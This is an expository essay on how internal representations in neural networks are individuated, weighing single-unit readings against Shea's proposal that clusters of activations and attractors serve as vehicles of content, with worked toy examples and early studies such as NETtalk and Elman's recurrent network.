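# How internal representations in neural networks are individuated, and whether their types are symbols

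## What is a representation in a neural network, and why is it hard to say where one begins and ends?

In philosophy of mind, a representation is something inside a system that is about something else. Trained neural networks seem to contain representations. A network that sorts photographs correctly passes through internal states between picture and answer, and some of those states are plausibly about what the picture shows. To individuate representations is to say which internal states count as the same representation and which count as different ones. Philosophers were already arguing about how to do this around 1990, for networks that were tiny by present standards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, now face the same question in language models with billions of weights.

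Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve the word "representation" for internal components whose function is to carry information about things outside the system and so bring about suitable behaviour. Machine-learning papers often use it more loosely, for any pattern of activity between input and output. Under the narrower definition, whether any given pattern represents anything is an open question.

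### A network with two hidden units

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units, nodes or neurons, joined by connections that each have a strength, or weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as setting it to zero below a threshold. Units usually come in layers. Input units take in the data, output units give the answer, and any layer between them is a hidden layer.

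A very small case is enough to show the problem. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and is on when exactly one switch is up. A network has to work out from the switches whether the lamp is on. Each of its two input units has activation 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down. The output should be 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for a lamp that is off. Between them sit two hidden units, H1 and H2, with the following arithmetic:

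- H1 = bottom + top
- H2 = bottom + top − 1, or zero if that is negative
- output = H1 − 2 × H2

When only the bottom switch is up, H1 is 1 and H2 is 0, so the output is 1. When both are up, H1 is 2 and H2 is 1, and the output is 0, as it should be.

The list of activations in a layer for one input is an activation vector. Here it is (1, 0) for the bottom switch alone and (2, 1) for both switches. With one axis for H1 and another for H2, each activation vector is a point in a plane, called the hidden layer's *state space*. A layer with a thousand units has a state space of a thousand dimensions, which can't be drawn, but distances between points are defined in the same way.

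If the sensors are slightly off, the raised bottom switch might register as 0.9 and the lowered top switch as 0.2. The hidden layer then goes to (1.1, 0.1), a point it has not occupied before, and the output is 0.9, still close to 1. The arithmetic describes everything that happens in the network, but we can't tell from it whether this is the same representation as (1, 0), imperfectly produced, or a different one.

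### Content, vehicle and realizer

In an ordinary digital computer, we can say what a representation is and where it begins and ends. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2003) uses this case as his point of comparison in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. Any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts might count as a 0, and any higher voltage as a 1. If three wires stand at 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 volts, those voltages are the *realizer*, the particular physical state on this occasion. The circuits treat them as the string 101, which is the *vehicle*, the item that carries a content. The *content* is what the vehicle stands for, perhaps the number five. If the wires then change to 2.4, 0.9 and 4.0 volts, the realizer is new but the vehicle is again 101. These are two *tokens*, or occurrences, of one *type*.

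The same vehicle can also have different contents, since another program might use 101 for a colour. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* uses Lois Lane to illustrate how one content can have several vehicles. She thinks of the same man sometimes as Superman and sometimes as Clark Kent. The two thoughts lead her to act differently, so a psychologist needs to distinguish them by something other than whom they are about. Following Shea's later work, the paper counts two internal states as the same vehicle type when they are alike in the respects to which the system's processing is sensitive.

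Shea calls such a sorting a *syntax*. He uses the word in a minimal sense, for any way of sorting a system's internal states into vehicle types based on how the system works and not on what the states mean. Classical symbols must, among other things, combine as words do in a sentence. Shea deliberately leaves out this requirement because including it might settle in advance that neural networks have no representations.

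Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers sometimes use "feature" for an internal component, such as a unit, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two is useful because evidence about what a network represents may not settle which of its states do the representing, or vice versa.

### Why there is no code to look up

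The computer is the easy case because engineers chose the code, and the cut-off between 0 and 1 is a property of the transistors they built it from. People also choose what a neural network's output units represent. Someone training a network to classify faces, for example, decides that one output unit is for male and another for female. Nobody decides what the hidden units represent. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The desired outputs do not specify what any hidden activation should be.

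More than one arrangement of the hidden layer can therefore meet the same demand. In the staircase example, let H1 be bottom − top and H2 be top − bottom, again with zero in place of any negative result, and let the output simply add the two. This "difference" network gives the right answer in all four cases, just as the "counting" network above does. Their hidden layers have little in common:

| Switches up | Lamp | Counting network (H1, H2) | Difference network (H1, H2) |
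|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bottom only | on | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| top only | on | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| both | off | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The vector (1, 0) occurs in both networks. In the counting network it occurs when exactly one switch is up, whichever it is, and in the difference network only when the bottom switch alone is up. A list of what each hidden state means in one network would therefore give wrong meanings for the other.

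Larger networks behave in the same way. According to Shea, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same samples for the same task, usually end up with weights that have no obvious similarity, because the weights depend on the random starting values and the order of the samples. In a well-known demonstration, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another network on the same sixteen propositions and one more. If each proposition had its own place in the network, the addition should have shown up as an extra part. Instead, the two networks differed in many ways throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition.

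### Reading the network unit by unit

The oldest general answer treats hidden units as if they were output units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two schemes. In a local representation, each unit stands for one whole entity, with one unit for chimpanzees, for example, and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. They suggest that each active unit in such a pattern stands for a "microfeature" of the entity, and that the whole pattern stands for the combination of those microfeatures.

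This reading is attractive partly because it comes with a method, which is to collect the inputs that activate a unit and see what they share. It also fits with a useful property of distributed patterns. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a weight change that records that chimpanzees like onions will also raise the network's estimate that gorillas do, without a separate mechanism. The reading has also had successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the units of language-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

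The first problem with it as a general account appears when one applies the method to every unit, not only the striking ones. Often the inputs that activate a unit have nothing in common, and one can only list them. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, an example that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting such units into narrower parts, reports that in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, one unit responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. This is now called polysemanticity. Philosophers would say that the contents are disjunctive, meaning that the unit in ResNet50 stands for lipstick *or* wild boars.

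*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 attempt to write a short explanation for each unit of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For more than 1,000 units, the explanation correlated with the unit's actual behaviour at 0.8 or better. For the vast majority, it did not capture the behaviour. Short explanations therefore work for some units, but a theory of representation has to cover the others too.

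There is also a mathematical reason not to expect one feature per unit. If a layer only multiplies and adds, one can rotate the axes of its state space and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation without changing any output, so the units are one choice of coordinates among many. Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes somewhat special. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* acknowledges this effect but finds it too weak to eliminate polysemantic units. Some researchers still defend single units, as the title *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests.

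Disjunctive contents would be acceptable if they explained something, but Shea doubts that they do. A list such as "lipstick or wild boars" describes what has activated the unit so far and gives no reason to expect a correct response to the next picture. Hinton and colleagues could reply that generalisation comes from overlap between patterns. That seems right, but the explanation then depends on how close whole patterns are to each other, and it would work equally well if the individual units represented nothing in particular.

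The unit-by-unit reading also makes the content of every pattern depend on every unit. If we give the counting network a third hidden unit that copies the bottom switch, and connect it to the output with a weight of 0.01, the outputs hardly change. But the state for "bottom only" is now (1, 0, 1) and the state for "top only" is (1, 0, 0), so on this reading one representation has become two, and the content of each now includes whether the bottom switch is on. A defender might exclude units with so little influence on the output, but would then need a rule for how much influence is enough, and the microfeature idea does not provide one. Shea makes the general point that adding or removing a unit, or revising the content of a single unit, alters the content of every pattern in the layer.

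It follows that two networks will seldom share contents, since their units seldom match. Of the objections to treating units as representations, this is the one that later evidence has weakened most. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) notes that early studies found little direct matching of units between networks, whereas later work identified "universal" neurons, with consistent meanings, across separately trained GPT-2 models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also cites findings of similarity down to the level of individual units, but warns that how much networks seem to converge depends heavily on the measure of similarity. For example, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the score for universal neurons takes a unit's best correlation with any unit of another network and subtracts its best correlation with randomly rotated units of that network. By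 this score, the medium-sized GPT-2 has a smaller share of universal neurons than the small one, but the subtracted baseline can itself vary with model size, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. None of these findings establishes a vocabulary of units that covers a whole network and is shared with other networks.

Shea thinks the method's worst consequence concerns untrained networks. A hidden unit in the staircase network might start with random weights of 0.7 from the bottom switch and −0.2 from the top. Its activation is then 0.7 when only the bottom switch is up, 0.5 when both are up, and zero otherwise. The unit is active exactly when the bottom switch is up, so the method assigns it that content before any training. Shea takes this as a reduction to absurdity, because there is no reason to think the states of a randomly connected network are about anything. The argument is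 strong against the method as it stands, but weaker if we add that a unit represents only what training has shaped it to respond to. Anyone who adds this condition, however, concedes that a correlation between unit and input is not enough for representation.

Ramsey and other philosophers argued that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common, when described in terms of units and weights, that could support a generalisation. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, there is strong reason to doubt that beliefs as common sense conceives them exist. The view that they don't exist is called eliminativism.

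### Four requirements for a better answer

The clause about vocabulary leaves a way out, since networks that differ in their weights may still be alike under some other description. Shea lists what such a description would have to do to count as a syntax for neural networks:

1. It abstracts from the individual weights and the exact patterns of activation.
2. It picks out something in the network that could be how the network does its task.
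3. It can apply to other networks that have learned the same task.
4. It helps to explain why the network responds correctly to new inputs, from outside the training set.

It is easy to meet some of these requirements but hard to meet them all. A complete list of weights specifies exactly how a network works, but it fits only that network. The rule "on when exactly one switch is up" fits both staircase networks but doesn't explain how either of them gets its answer. Shea wants a description between these two, coarse enough for different networks to share but still fixed by the network's units and weights.

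The requirement about new inputs does the most to distinguish Shea's project from simply recording past patterns. The first network that Ramsey and colleagues built had "Dogs have legs" in its training set but not "Cats have legs", and it answered correctly when they tested it on the proposition about cats. It also rejected "Cats have scales", another new proposition. A record of past patterns cannot explain these answers, because a new input produces a new pattern. On Shea's explanation, the network must put the new input through the same operations as some of the old ones, and the new case must share some property with the old cases that makes those operations give the right result again. The operations are syntactic, but the shared property is a fact about cats and dogs, so mentioning it already gives the network's states a content. Shea concludes that one has to work out the vehicles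 and their contents together, even though the vehicles must in the end be identifiable without reference to what they mean.

We then have to check case by case whether two networks share a syntax. Shea requires only that the description be *able* to carry over, and the staircase example shows why he should not require more. The counting network puts "bottom only" and "top only" at one point and keeps "none" and "both" apart, while the difference network does the reverse. We could still sort both networks' hidden states by whether the lamp is on, but this would only repeat the output. In each network, it would also group together two points that are farther from each other than from a point in the other group. Shea proposes that the vehicle is a cluster, a group of points that lie close together in a hidden layer's state space and apart from the rest.

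## How are clusters of activations found, and why might they be the units?

Whether a hidden layer has clusters depends on where its activation vectors fall, which is easy to check in a trained network. Shea describes the procedure for a network that sorts its inputs into classes:

1. Train the network until it gives the right output for most of the training samples.
2. Keep the weights fixed and present the samples again.
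3. For each sample with a correct output, record the activation of every hidden unit.
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of recorded activation vectors.
5. Group together vectors that are close to all the other members of their group and comparatively far from everything else.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line one: take the difference in each unit's activation, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. Suppose that a layer has two hidden units, and that four samples give the vectors A to D:

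| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| B (0.8, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| C (0.1, 0.9) | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.14 |
| D (0.2, 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0 |

A and B are 0.14 apart, and so are C and D, but the points in one pair are at least 0.85 from those in the other. The layer therefore has two clusters. If a new input gives (0.85, 0.15), that point is 0.07 from both A and B and 0.92 from D, the nearer of C and D. It falls in the first cluster, although the layer has never been in exactly that state before.

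No particular distance counts as "close". If all the activations were ten times larger, all the distances would be too, and the groups would stay the same. Shea compares distances only within one layer of one network.

With four points the groups are obvious. For larger sets, researchers often use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector as its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen distance gives the clusters at that distance. The method needs a rule for measuring the distance between two groups. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, lists three common ones: the distance between the nearest members, the distance between the farthest members (called complete linkage), and the average distance between members of the two groups. For the pairs AB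 and CD, these distances are 0.85, 1.13 and 0.99. All three rules give the same tree for these four points, but they can disagree when clusters are long and thin or when stray points lie between them.

### What the early analyses found

The best-known case is NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it to produce the sound, or phoneme, of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% of phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined patterns across all the hidden units. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden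 activations over all its occurrences. They then clustered the resulting 79 vectors, each of 80 numbers, by complete linkage.

The top of the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units with matching functions across networks, but the trees were the same apart from some details. A cluster looks like the kind of description Shea asks for, one that doesn't depend on the individual weights and can apply to another network.

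The 26 output units coded features of pronunciation, including three for vowel height, so the desired outputs already partly separated vowels from consonants. The hidden layer could therefore have been only anticipating the output. Rosenberg's own study avoids this problem because it used a version of NETtalk in which each phoneme had its own output unit. He recorded the hidden layer on 1,000 words that had not been in the training set, left out the wrong answers, and averaged the activations for each of 48 phonemes. One main cluster contained only vowels, and the other contained consonants, with two exceptions.

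Rosenberg also compared the clusters with the network's mistakes. The network tended to confuse vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, and among vowels it more often confused those that speakers form in similar ways. This is some evidence that closeness in the hidden layer affects the network's output, although the fit between the vowel errors and the two dimensions of pronunciation he tested narrowly missed statistical significance.

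The two studies differ below the top split. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that vowels grouped next by letter and consonants more by sound. In Rosenberg's tree, vowels grouped by tongue position, and consonants mostly by the letter that typically spells them. The networks had different output codes and the studies averaged over different sets of inputs, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

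Elman (1990) applied the same technique to a network that predicted the next word in a stream of very short sentences, such as "woman smash plate". It was a simple recurrent network, which copies its hidden activations after each word into a set of extra units and feeds them back in with the next word. The hidden layer's state therefore depends on the current word and the words before it. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so nothing in the input code indicated that "cat" and "mouse" were alike.

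After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the whole stream of more than 27,000 words through the network again, and averaged each word's vectors of 150 hidden activations across its occurrences. Clustering these averages into a tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they take a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Elman then replaced every "man" with a new word, "zog". Without any further training, the average for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as the average for "man" had.

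Shea also cites a 1990 network by Jordan Pollack that learned to compress a sentence's phrase structure into one vector and to unpack it again. Verb phrases formed one cluster and prepositional phrases another, although the training data did not explicitly give these categories. But single units in such networks can also distinguish some types of phrase, so this result alone does not favour clusters over single units.

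### Clusters of averages and clusters of states

Elman's method has a weakness, which he points out in a footnote credited to Tony Plate. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same words as other nouns. Averaging over all the contexts of each word will therefore give similar averages for two nouns, and this could happen even without learning. The same doubt applies to the result for "zog", because "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts where "man" would have appeared. Plate's remedy is to cluster the individual activation vectors and check that those for one word lie closer to each other than to those for other words.

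Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the clusters depend heavily on how the activations are averaged. They trained a similar network on Elman's task. When they averaged the hidden activations by current word, as Elman had, nouns and verbs separated poorly. When they averaged by the word to be predicted, the grammatical categories came out much more clearly. Averaging the *change* in activation that each word caused also worked well. They also clustered words without the network, using only the probabilities in the text of each word following each other word, and got a tree very similar to the one for current words.

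Chater and Conkey conclude that there is no single best clustering that the various methods approximate, and that each tree reflects a different statistic of the text. The network has still learned something real about the text, but their results are a problem for anyone who wants to identify its representations from such a tree, because the same network yields several trees and the researcher chooses among them by deciding what to average.

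Shea's procedure avoids this choice by grouping the vectors for individual samples. The trees therefore support his proposal only indirectly, because averages can form neat clusters even when the individual states overlap. If the states for nouns filled half the space evenly and the states for verbs filled the other half, the two averages would be far apart, but there would be no gap between the groups.

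Some evidence does concern individual states. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which is a set of numbered states with rules for which letters can come next from each. The hidden activation patterns formed clusters that corresponded to states of the grammar. A more recent example is a small colour classifier that Townsend (2023) uses as an illustration in *Representation in Neural Networks*. It has only three hidden units, so one can plot its activation vectors directly. The vectors fall into groups that suit sorting inputs into five colours. These cases show that the clusters Shea needs do occur, but not how common they are.

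### Two versions of the proposal

The researchers who ran these analyses wanted to understand how their networks worked. Shea observes that they did not claim that the hidden layer computes over clusters. He makes that claim in his thesis, and in his later article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), he urges philosophers to say explicitly which items in a network they take to carry content. The thesis offers two versions of the claim about clusters.

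In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the centres of the clusters. Every other pattern is a combination of these and gets its content from them. In our example, the centres are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and B, at (0.8, 0.2), is 93% of the first plus 7% of the second. Each pattern is a separate item, as it was when we read the network unit by unit, but it is now made up of whole patterns.

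The arithmetic is harder to interpret for A. Getting (0.9, 0.1) takes 107% of the first centre minus 7% of the second, and it is not clear what a negative share of a content would be. In a layer with more clusters than units, the same pattern can also be built from the centres in more than one way. Shea suggests that some clusters may themselves be combinations of more basic ones, and that principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, might identify the basic ones. But he warns that many other sets of basic patterns would account for the same points.

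In the radical version, all the patterns in a cluster are tokens of one type. The network turns an input into a cluster and the cluster into an output. This description omits the exact activations, just as we omit exact voltages when we describe a computer's wires as carrying 101. A, B and the new input at (0.85, 0.15) are three occurrences of the same vehicle. This also explains how a network can put a new input through the same operations as old ones. Shea cites several experiments in which new samples landed in clusters that training samples had formed.

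Shea calls the radical version more powerful but thinks the modest one is enough for his purposes. The radical version seems the better candidate for a theory of types, because the modest one still counts A and B as different items and needs an account of how every mixture gets its meaning.

### Why closeness should matter

We could sort activation vectors in many ways, for example by which unit is most active or by whether the activations add up to more than 1. Shea argues that closeness is special because nearby points give the next layer nearly the same input. The weights are fixed after training, so any variation in that layer comes from variation in the hidden activations.

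A unit in the next layer with weights of 2 and −1 computes a weighted sum of 1.7 for A, 1.4 for B, −0.7 for C and −0.4 for D. The new input gives 1.55, between A and B. In general, the sums for two points can differ by at most the distance between the points multiplied by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For A and B this limit is 0.14 × 2.24, or about 0.32, and the actual difference is 0.3. The functions units usually apply to their sums, such as setting negative values to zero, do not increase the difference.

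The architecture guarantees similar treatment only for points that are *sufficiently* close, and the larger the weights, the closer the points must be. Shea's claim that nearby points are guaranteed similar treatment whatever the weights is therefore too strong. Suppose the next unit has weights of 10 and −10, subtracts 7 from the weighted sum, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is 1 for A and 0 for B, although A and B are in the same cluster.

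Distant points can also have the same effect on the next layer. With weights of 1 and 1, the next unit receives exactly 1 from all four points, even though A and C are at opposite ends of the space. If this is the only unit in the next layer, the difference between the two clusters has no effect on anything the network does afterwards. The clusters are real features of the hidden layer, but it would be odd to say that the system distinguishes two types of vehicle. If we add a second unit with weights of 1 and −1, it receives 0.8 and 0.6 from A and B, and −0.8 and −0.6 from C and D. The difference between the clusters can now affect what the network does, although the hidden layer hasn't changed.

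The difference network for the staircase lamp has this feature too. Its output is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the two points are 1.41 apart.

Shea knows that weights can bring distant points together. He thinks this has to happen somewhere, because inputs in the same class may be scattered widely over the input layer, and training requires them to end up together at the output. He replies that closeness is the only way to ensure similar treatment that is built into the architecture, so we should expect the hidden layers to bring points together on the way to the output. This is a good reason to look for clusters in a network with several layers, but it does not show that they must be there, since the last set of weights may do much of the work of bringing points together by itself, as it does in the difference network.

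### Measuring distance by its effects

Shea proposes a refinement, processing topography analysis, which measures distances in a hidden layer by the difference they make to the next layer's response. If the next layer is the single unit with weights of 1 and 1, the distance between A and C is zero. If it is the unit that subtracts 7, the distance between A and B is 1.

Measuring distances by their effects also deals with a problem about scale. In a network like the staircase ones, we can make one hidden unit's activations ten times larger by raising its incoming weights, then make its outgoing weights ten times smaller. The outputs and the distances measured by effects stay the same, but raw distances along that unit's axis become ten times longer, which may change the clusters.

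Measuring the distance between activations only by their effects on the next layer, however, may erase important clusters. In a network with one hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so the method would just reproduce differences between outputs. In Rosenberg's version of NETtalk, a perfect output has one active unit, so any two phonemes differ by the same amount, whether they are two vowels or a vowel and a consonant. To the extent that the outputs were right, the method would lose the division into vowels and consonants, which is the most striking result of cluster analysis.

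Shea's suggested procedure is less drastic because it corrects existing clusters. Researchers would measure, at every point in the space, how much a small change in activation alters the next layer's response, and draw borders where this sensitivity changes sharply. They would then consider merging clusters that lie in the same region and splitting any cluster that a border runs through. The decision also depends on whether the resulting clusters would have reasonably simple contents. Shea offers this as one illustration of the idea, which experiments would have to test.

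The procedure makes sense for units like those in NETtalk, whose S-shaped response makes them sensitive in the middle of their range and hardly sensitive at either end. But if the next layer only adds, as in the difference network, a small change in activation has the same effect everywhere, so there are no borders between clusters. All the clusters would then be candidates for merging, including those for "lamp on" and "lamp off". We would have to use their contents to keep them apart, which is awkward because the procedure is supposed to find the vehicles.

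So raw distance can group activation vectors that the network treats differently, while distance by effect can erase the intermediate groupings that made clusters interesting. Both measures still seem to rest on a sound idea, that later processing should treat vectors of the same type alike in the respects that matter to the task. Raw closeness is useful evidence that it does, but one has to check this against the weights.

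### Edges, levels and the number of clusters

Even with a settled measure of distance, some points will be hard to place. The vector (0.5, 0.5) is 0.42 from both B and D, so the radical version does not determine which type it belongs to. In a computer, the cut-off voltage of the transistors settles such cases, but a cluster has no cut-off. Elman describes the categories in his network as a "soft" hierarchy, in which some groups are very far apart and others have no sharp boundary between them. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries. This vagueness seems harmless as long as few inputs land between clusters. If many did, the claim that the layer sorts its inputs into types would be in doubt.

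The number of clusters can be just as uncertain. In the example with four points, cutting the tree at any distance between 0.14 and 0.85 gives two clusters under all three linkage rules, so the choice is easy. Real data are less tidy. For example, Rosenberg writes that NETtalk's consonants divided into "anywhere from five to ten major groups". Shea leaves the exact number to be settled by experience with particular networks and argues that unclear cases do not undermine the clear ones.

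In many cases, though, we may not need to choose. Shea allows for clusters of clusters, so a network might have separate clusters for dogs and cats within a larger cluster for mammals. One activation vector can then be a token of several types at once. In Elman's tree, "man" falls under humans, which fall under animate nouns, which fall under nouns.

The finer levels can matter to the processing. Within each cluster for a state of the grammar, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found smaller groups that depended on which letters had led the network to that state. A simple recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back in at the next step, so later processing can use these differences. The comparison with voltages fails here, because a computer's circuits treat 2.4 volts and 4.0 volts alike. Shea concedes this, and says that the radical version then needs several levels of syntax, with a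 lower level to describe the differences that the higher one leaves out.

If we keep adding finer levels, we eventually give every activation vector its own type, which is the sort of description that clusters were supposed to replace. Shea's requirement that a syntax help explain correct responses to new inputs suggests where to stop. A finer level is worth adding if it explains some successes that the coarser level can't.

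### Networks that keep changing

The procedure at the start of this section assumes that each sample puts the hidden layer into one state. In some recurrent networks, activity keeps circulating after the input arrives, and the state may change many times before it settles. An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating series of states, towards which such a network moves from a range of starting points. Shea suggests that attractors play the same role in these networks as clusters do in simpler ones.

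A pair of units that each strengthen themselves and weaken the other is enough to show how this works. At every step, both change at once:

- new H1 = 2 × H1 − H2
- new H2 = 2 × H2 − H1

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. From (0.6, 0.5), the network goes to (0.7, 0.4), then to (1, 0.1), then to (1, 0), where it stays. From (0.5, 0.6), it goes to (0, 1) and stays there. The two starting points are 0.14 apart, as close as A and B were, but they lead to opposite results. Every state in which H1 is larger ends at (1, 0), and every state in which H2 is larger ends at (0, 1). If we sort the states by where they end up, we get two types, and the network's own activity determines the sharp boundary between them.

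On this view, the vehicle is the process of moving towards an attractor, and the states it passes through are not themselves vehicles. Shea thinks this fits what we know of brains, which neuroscientists usually describe in terms of processes. He notes that others had already reached similar conclusions about recurrent networks. In 1998, McLeod, Plunkett and Rolls speculated that a stable point of attraction might be the connectionist equivalent of a symbol. Andy Clark, who reads simpler networks unit by unit, also considers attractors as possible vehicles in recurrent ones.

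Elman's recurrent network does not settle, however, because the next word arrives after a single step. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman explains that clusters of words were not enough for his purposes because they show that "window" is a noun, but not whether it is the subject, as in "The window broke", or the object, as in "The boy broke the window". He therefore used principal components analysis to study how the hidden layer of a network trained on more complex sentences encodes grammatical structure.

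Shea counts both attractors and such principal components as vehicles. An attractor depends on where the weights and inputs drive the network, whereas a principal component summarises how a collection of recorded states varies. States can vary widely along a direction without settling anywhere on it. Attractors therefore extend the proposal naturally to networks that settle. For networks whose states keep changing, such as Elman's, Shea has replaced groups of states with directions of variation, and it is not obvious that the argument from closeness still applies.

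## What gives a cluster its content?

A cluster could be a real feature of how a network works and still not be about anything. Rain on a roof collects in a few channels on its way to the gutter, and nobody thinks the channels represent where the drops fell. Shea agrees that correct outputs are not enough to show that a hidden layer represents something. His argument for giving content to clusters relies more specifically on the fact that trained networks often give correct answers for inputs they have never received.

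Suppose NETtalk, the network that turns spelling into speech sounds, pronounces a new word correctly, and each letter puts the hidden layer into an existing cluster. As with the propositions about cats and dogs, the best explanation is that the new cases share a relevant property with the old ones. Luck is unlikely, given how many networks succeed. Shea adds that the network tracks this property by means of the cluster, and he thinks that saying so attributes a content to the cluster.

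The argument applies to a network only if it meets four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies some inputs whose encodings differ from those of the training samples.
2. These inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples.
3. They do so because they share some property with the training samples.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

Shea moves too quickly when he says the explanation can't appeal to patterns in the input layer because the new patterns differ from all the old ones. Different patterns can still be similar. In the staircase network, the input (0.9, 0.2) is new, but its closeness to (1, 0) is enough to explain why the output is close to 1. It doesn't explain why an output close to 1 is *correct*. To explain that, we need a fact about the staircase, that only the bottom switch is up. So the argument gives us a reason to talk about content when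 we want to explain the network's success, but not when we only want to explain its output.

### From a cluster to a property

According to Shea, when the conditions hold, a cluster represents that the current sample has the property that is common to the samples in that cluster, distinctive of them, and causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. A property is constitutively relevant if having it is part of having the output property, as being a vowel is part of being the sound "ee".

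We can apply the rule to NETtalk if we assume that its individual activation vectors cluster as their averages did. The outputs represent speech sounds, so finding the content of one cluster might go like this:

- Collect the training samples that fall into the cluster and that the network gets right, such as the *a* in "cat", the *e* in "bed" and the *y* in "happy".
- List what they share. All are letters, all occur in English words, and all have vowel sounds. Perhaps all the words also come from the first half of the training list.
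- Drop anything with no bearing on the sound, such as the place in the list.
- Compare the other clusters. Their samples are also letters in English words, so these properties are not distinctive.

That leaves "this letter has a vowel sound" as the cluster's content, which is broader than any of the outputs. Shea also allows contents that are narrower than the outputs or cut across them. He mentions a network of Hinton's that learned to answer questions about family relationships. Its hidden layer became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although the training data did not label either.

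Real clusters can have exceptions. Rosenberg's consonant cluster had two, so being a consonant is not common to all its members. One could look for the content at a finer level, where clusters may have fewer exceptions, or accept a property that nearly all members share. The second option seems reasonable, but the rule would then need a limit on the number of exceptions.

Suppose the word "yacht" is new to the network, and its *y* falls into the vowel cluster because most of the training words with a *y* were like "happy". The hidden layer then wrongly represents the *y* as having a vowel sound. The rule allows for this error because only the training samples fix the cluster's content. If new samples counted too, the cluster would come to mean "vowel, or the *y* in 'yacht'", and the layer could never misrepresent a letter's sound.

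A mistake in the hidden layer usually leads to a wrong output, but the later weights might happen to produce the right sound for "yacht" anyway. Shea concedes that the clusters and their contents cannot explain such a success. The hidden layer can also be right when the output is wrong, as when the *a* in "father" falls into the vowel cluster but comes out like the *a* in "cat".

Since the state for "yacht" is false, its content must be something that can be true or false, which the word "vowel" on its own is not. Shea therefore takes the content of a cluster to be a whole claim, "this sample is P". Unlike the English sentence, the cluster doesn't have separate parts for the sample and the property. It is more like saying "Raining!" while looking out of the window, which philosophers call feature-placing. The claim is always about the network's current input, and the cluster gives the network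 no way to make the same claim about an earlier letter.

### Hard cases for the rule

In a well-known story, a neural network was trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It learned to separate photographs with tanks from photographs without them, but failed badly on a new batch. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. Shea, who has the story from a book by Andy Clark, notes that the researchers never published the work, so I will treat the story as a thought experiment.

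The original photographs in the "tank" cluster share two distinctive properties: they show tanks, and they have morning light. Shea says the network failed because it was sensitive to the wrong property. Yet under his rule the cluster can't represent morning light, because the light has no bearing on whether a photograph shows a tank. It can't represent tanks either, because tanks are not what makes new photographs fall into it. On a strict reading, the cluster represents nothing. This is awkward, because someone trying to repair the network would need to know that the cluster responds to morning light.

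Now suppose someone renames the same network's outputs "morning" and "afternoon". The weights and clusters don't change, but the network now classifies the new batch correctly, the light is relevant to the task, and the cluster represents morning light. Shea accepts that a change of labels outside the network can give a cluster content in this way. In his theory, hidden layers get their content from the outputs, and the outputs get theirs from the person who trains the network and decides what counts as correct.

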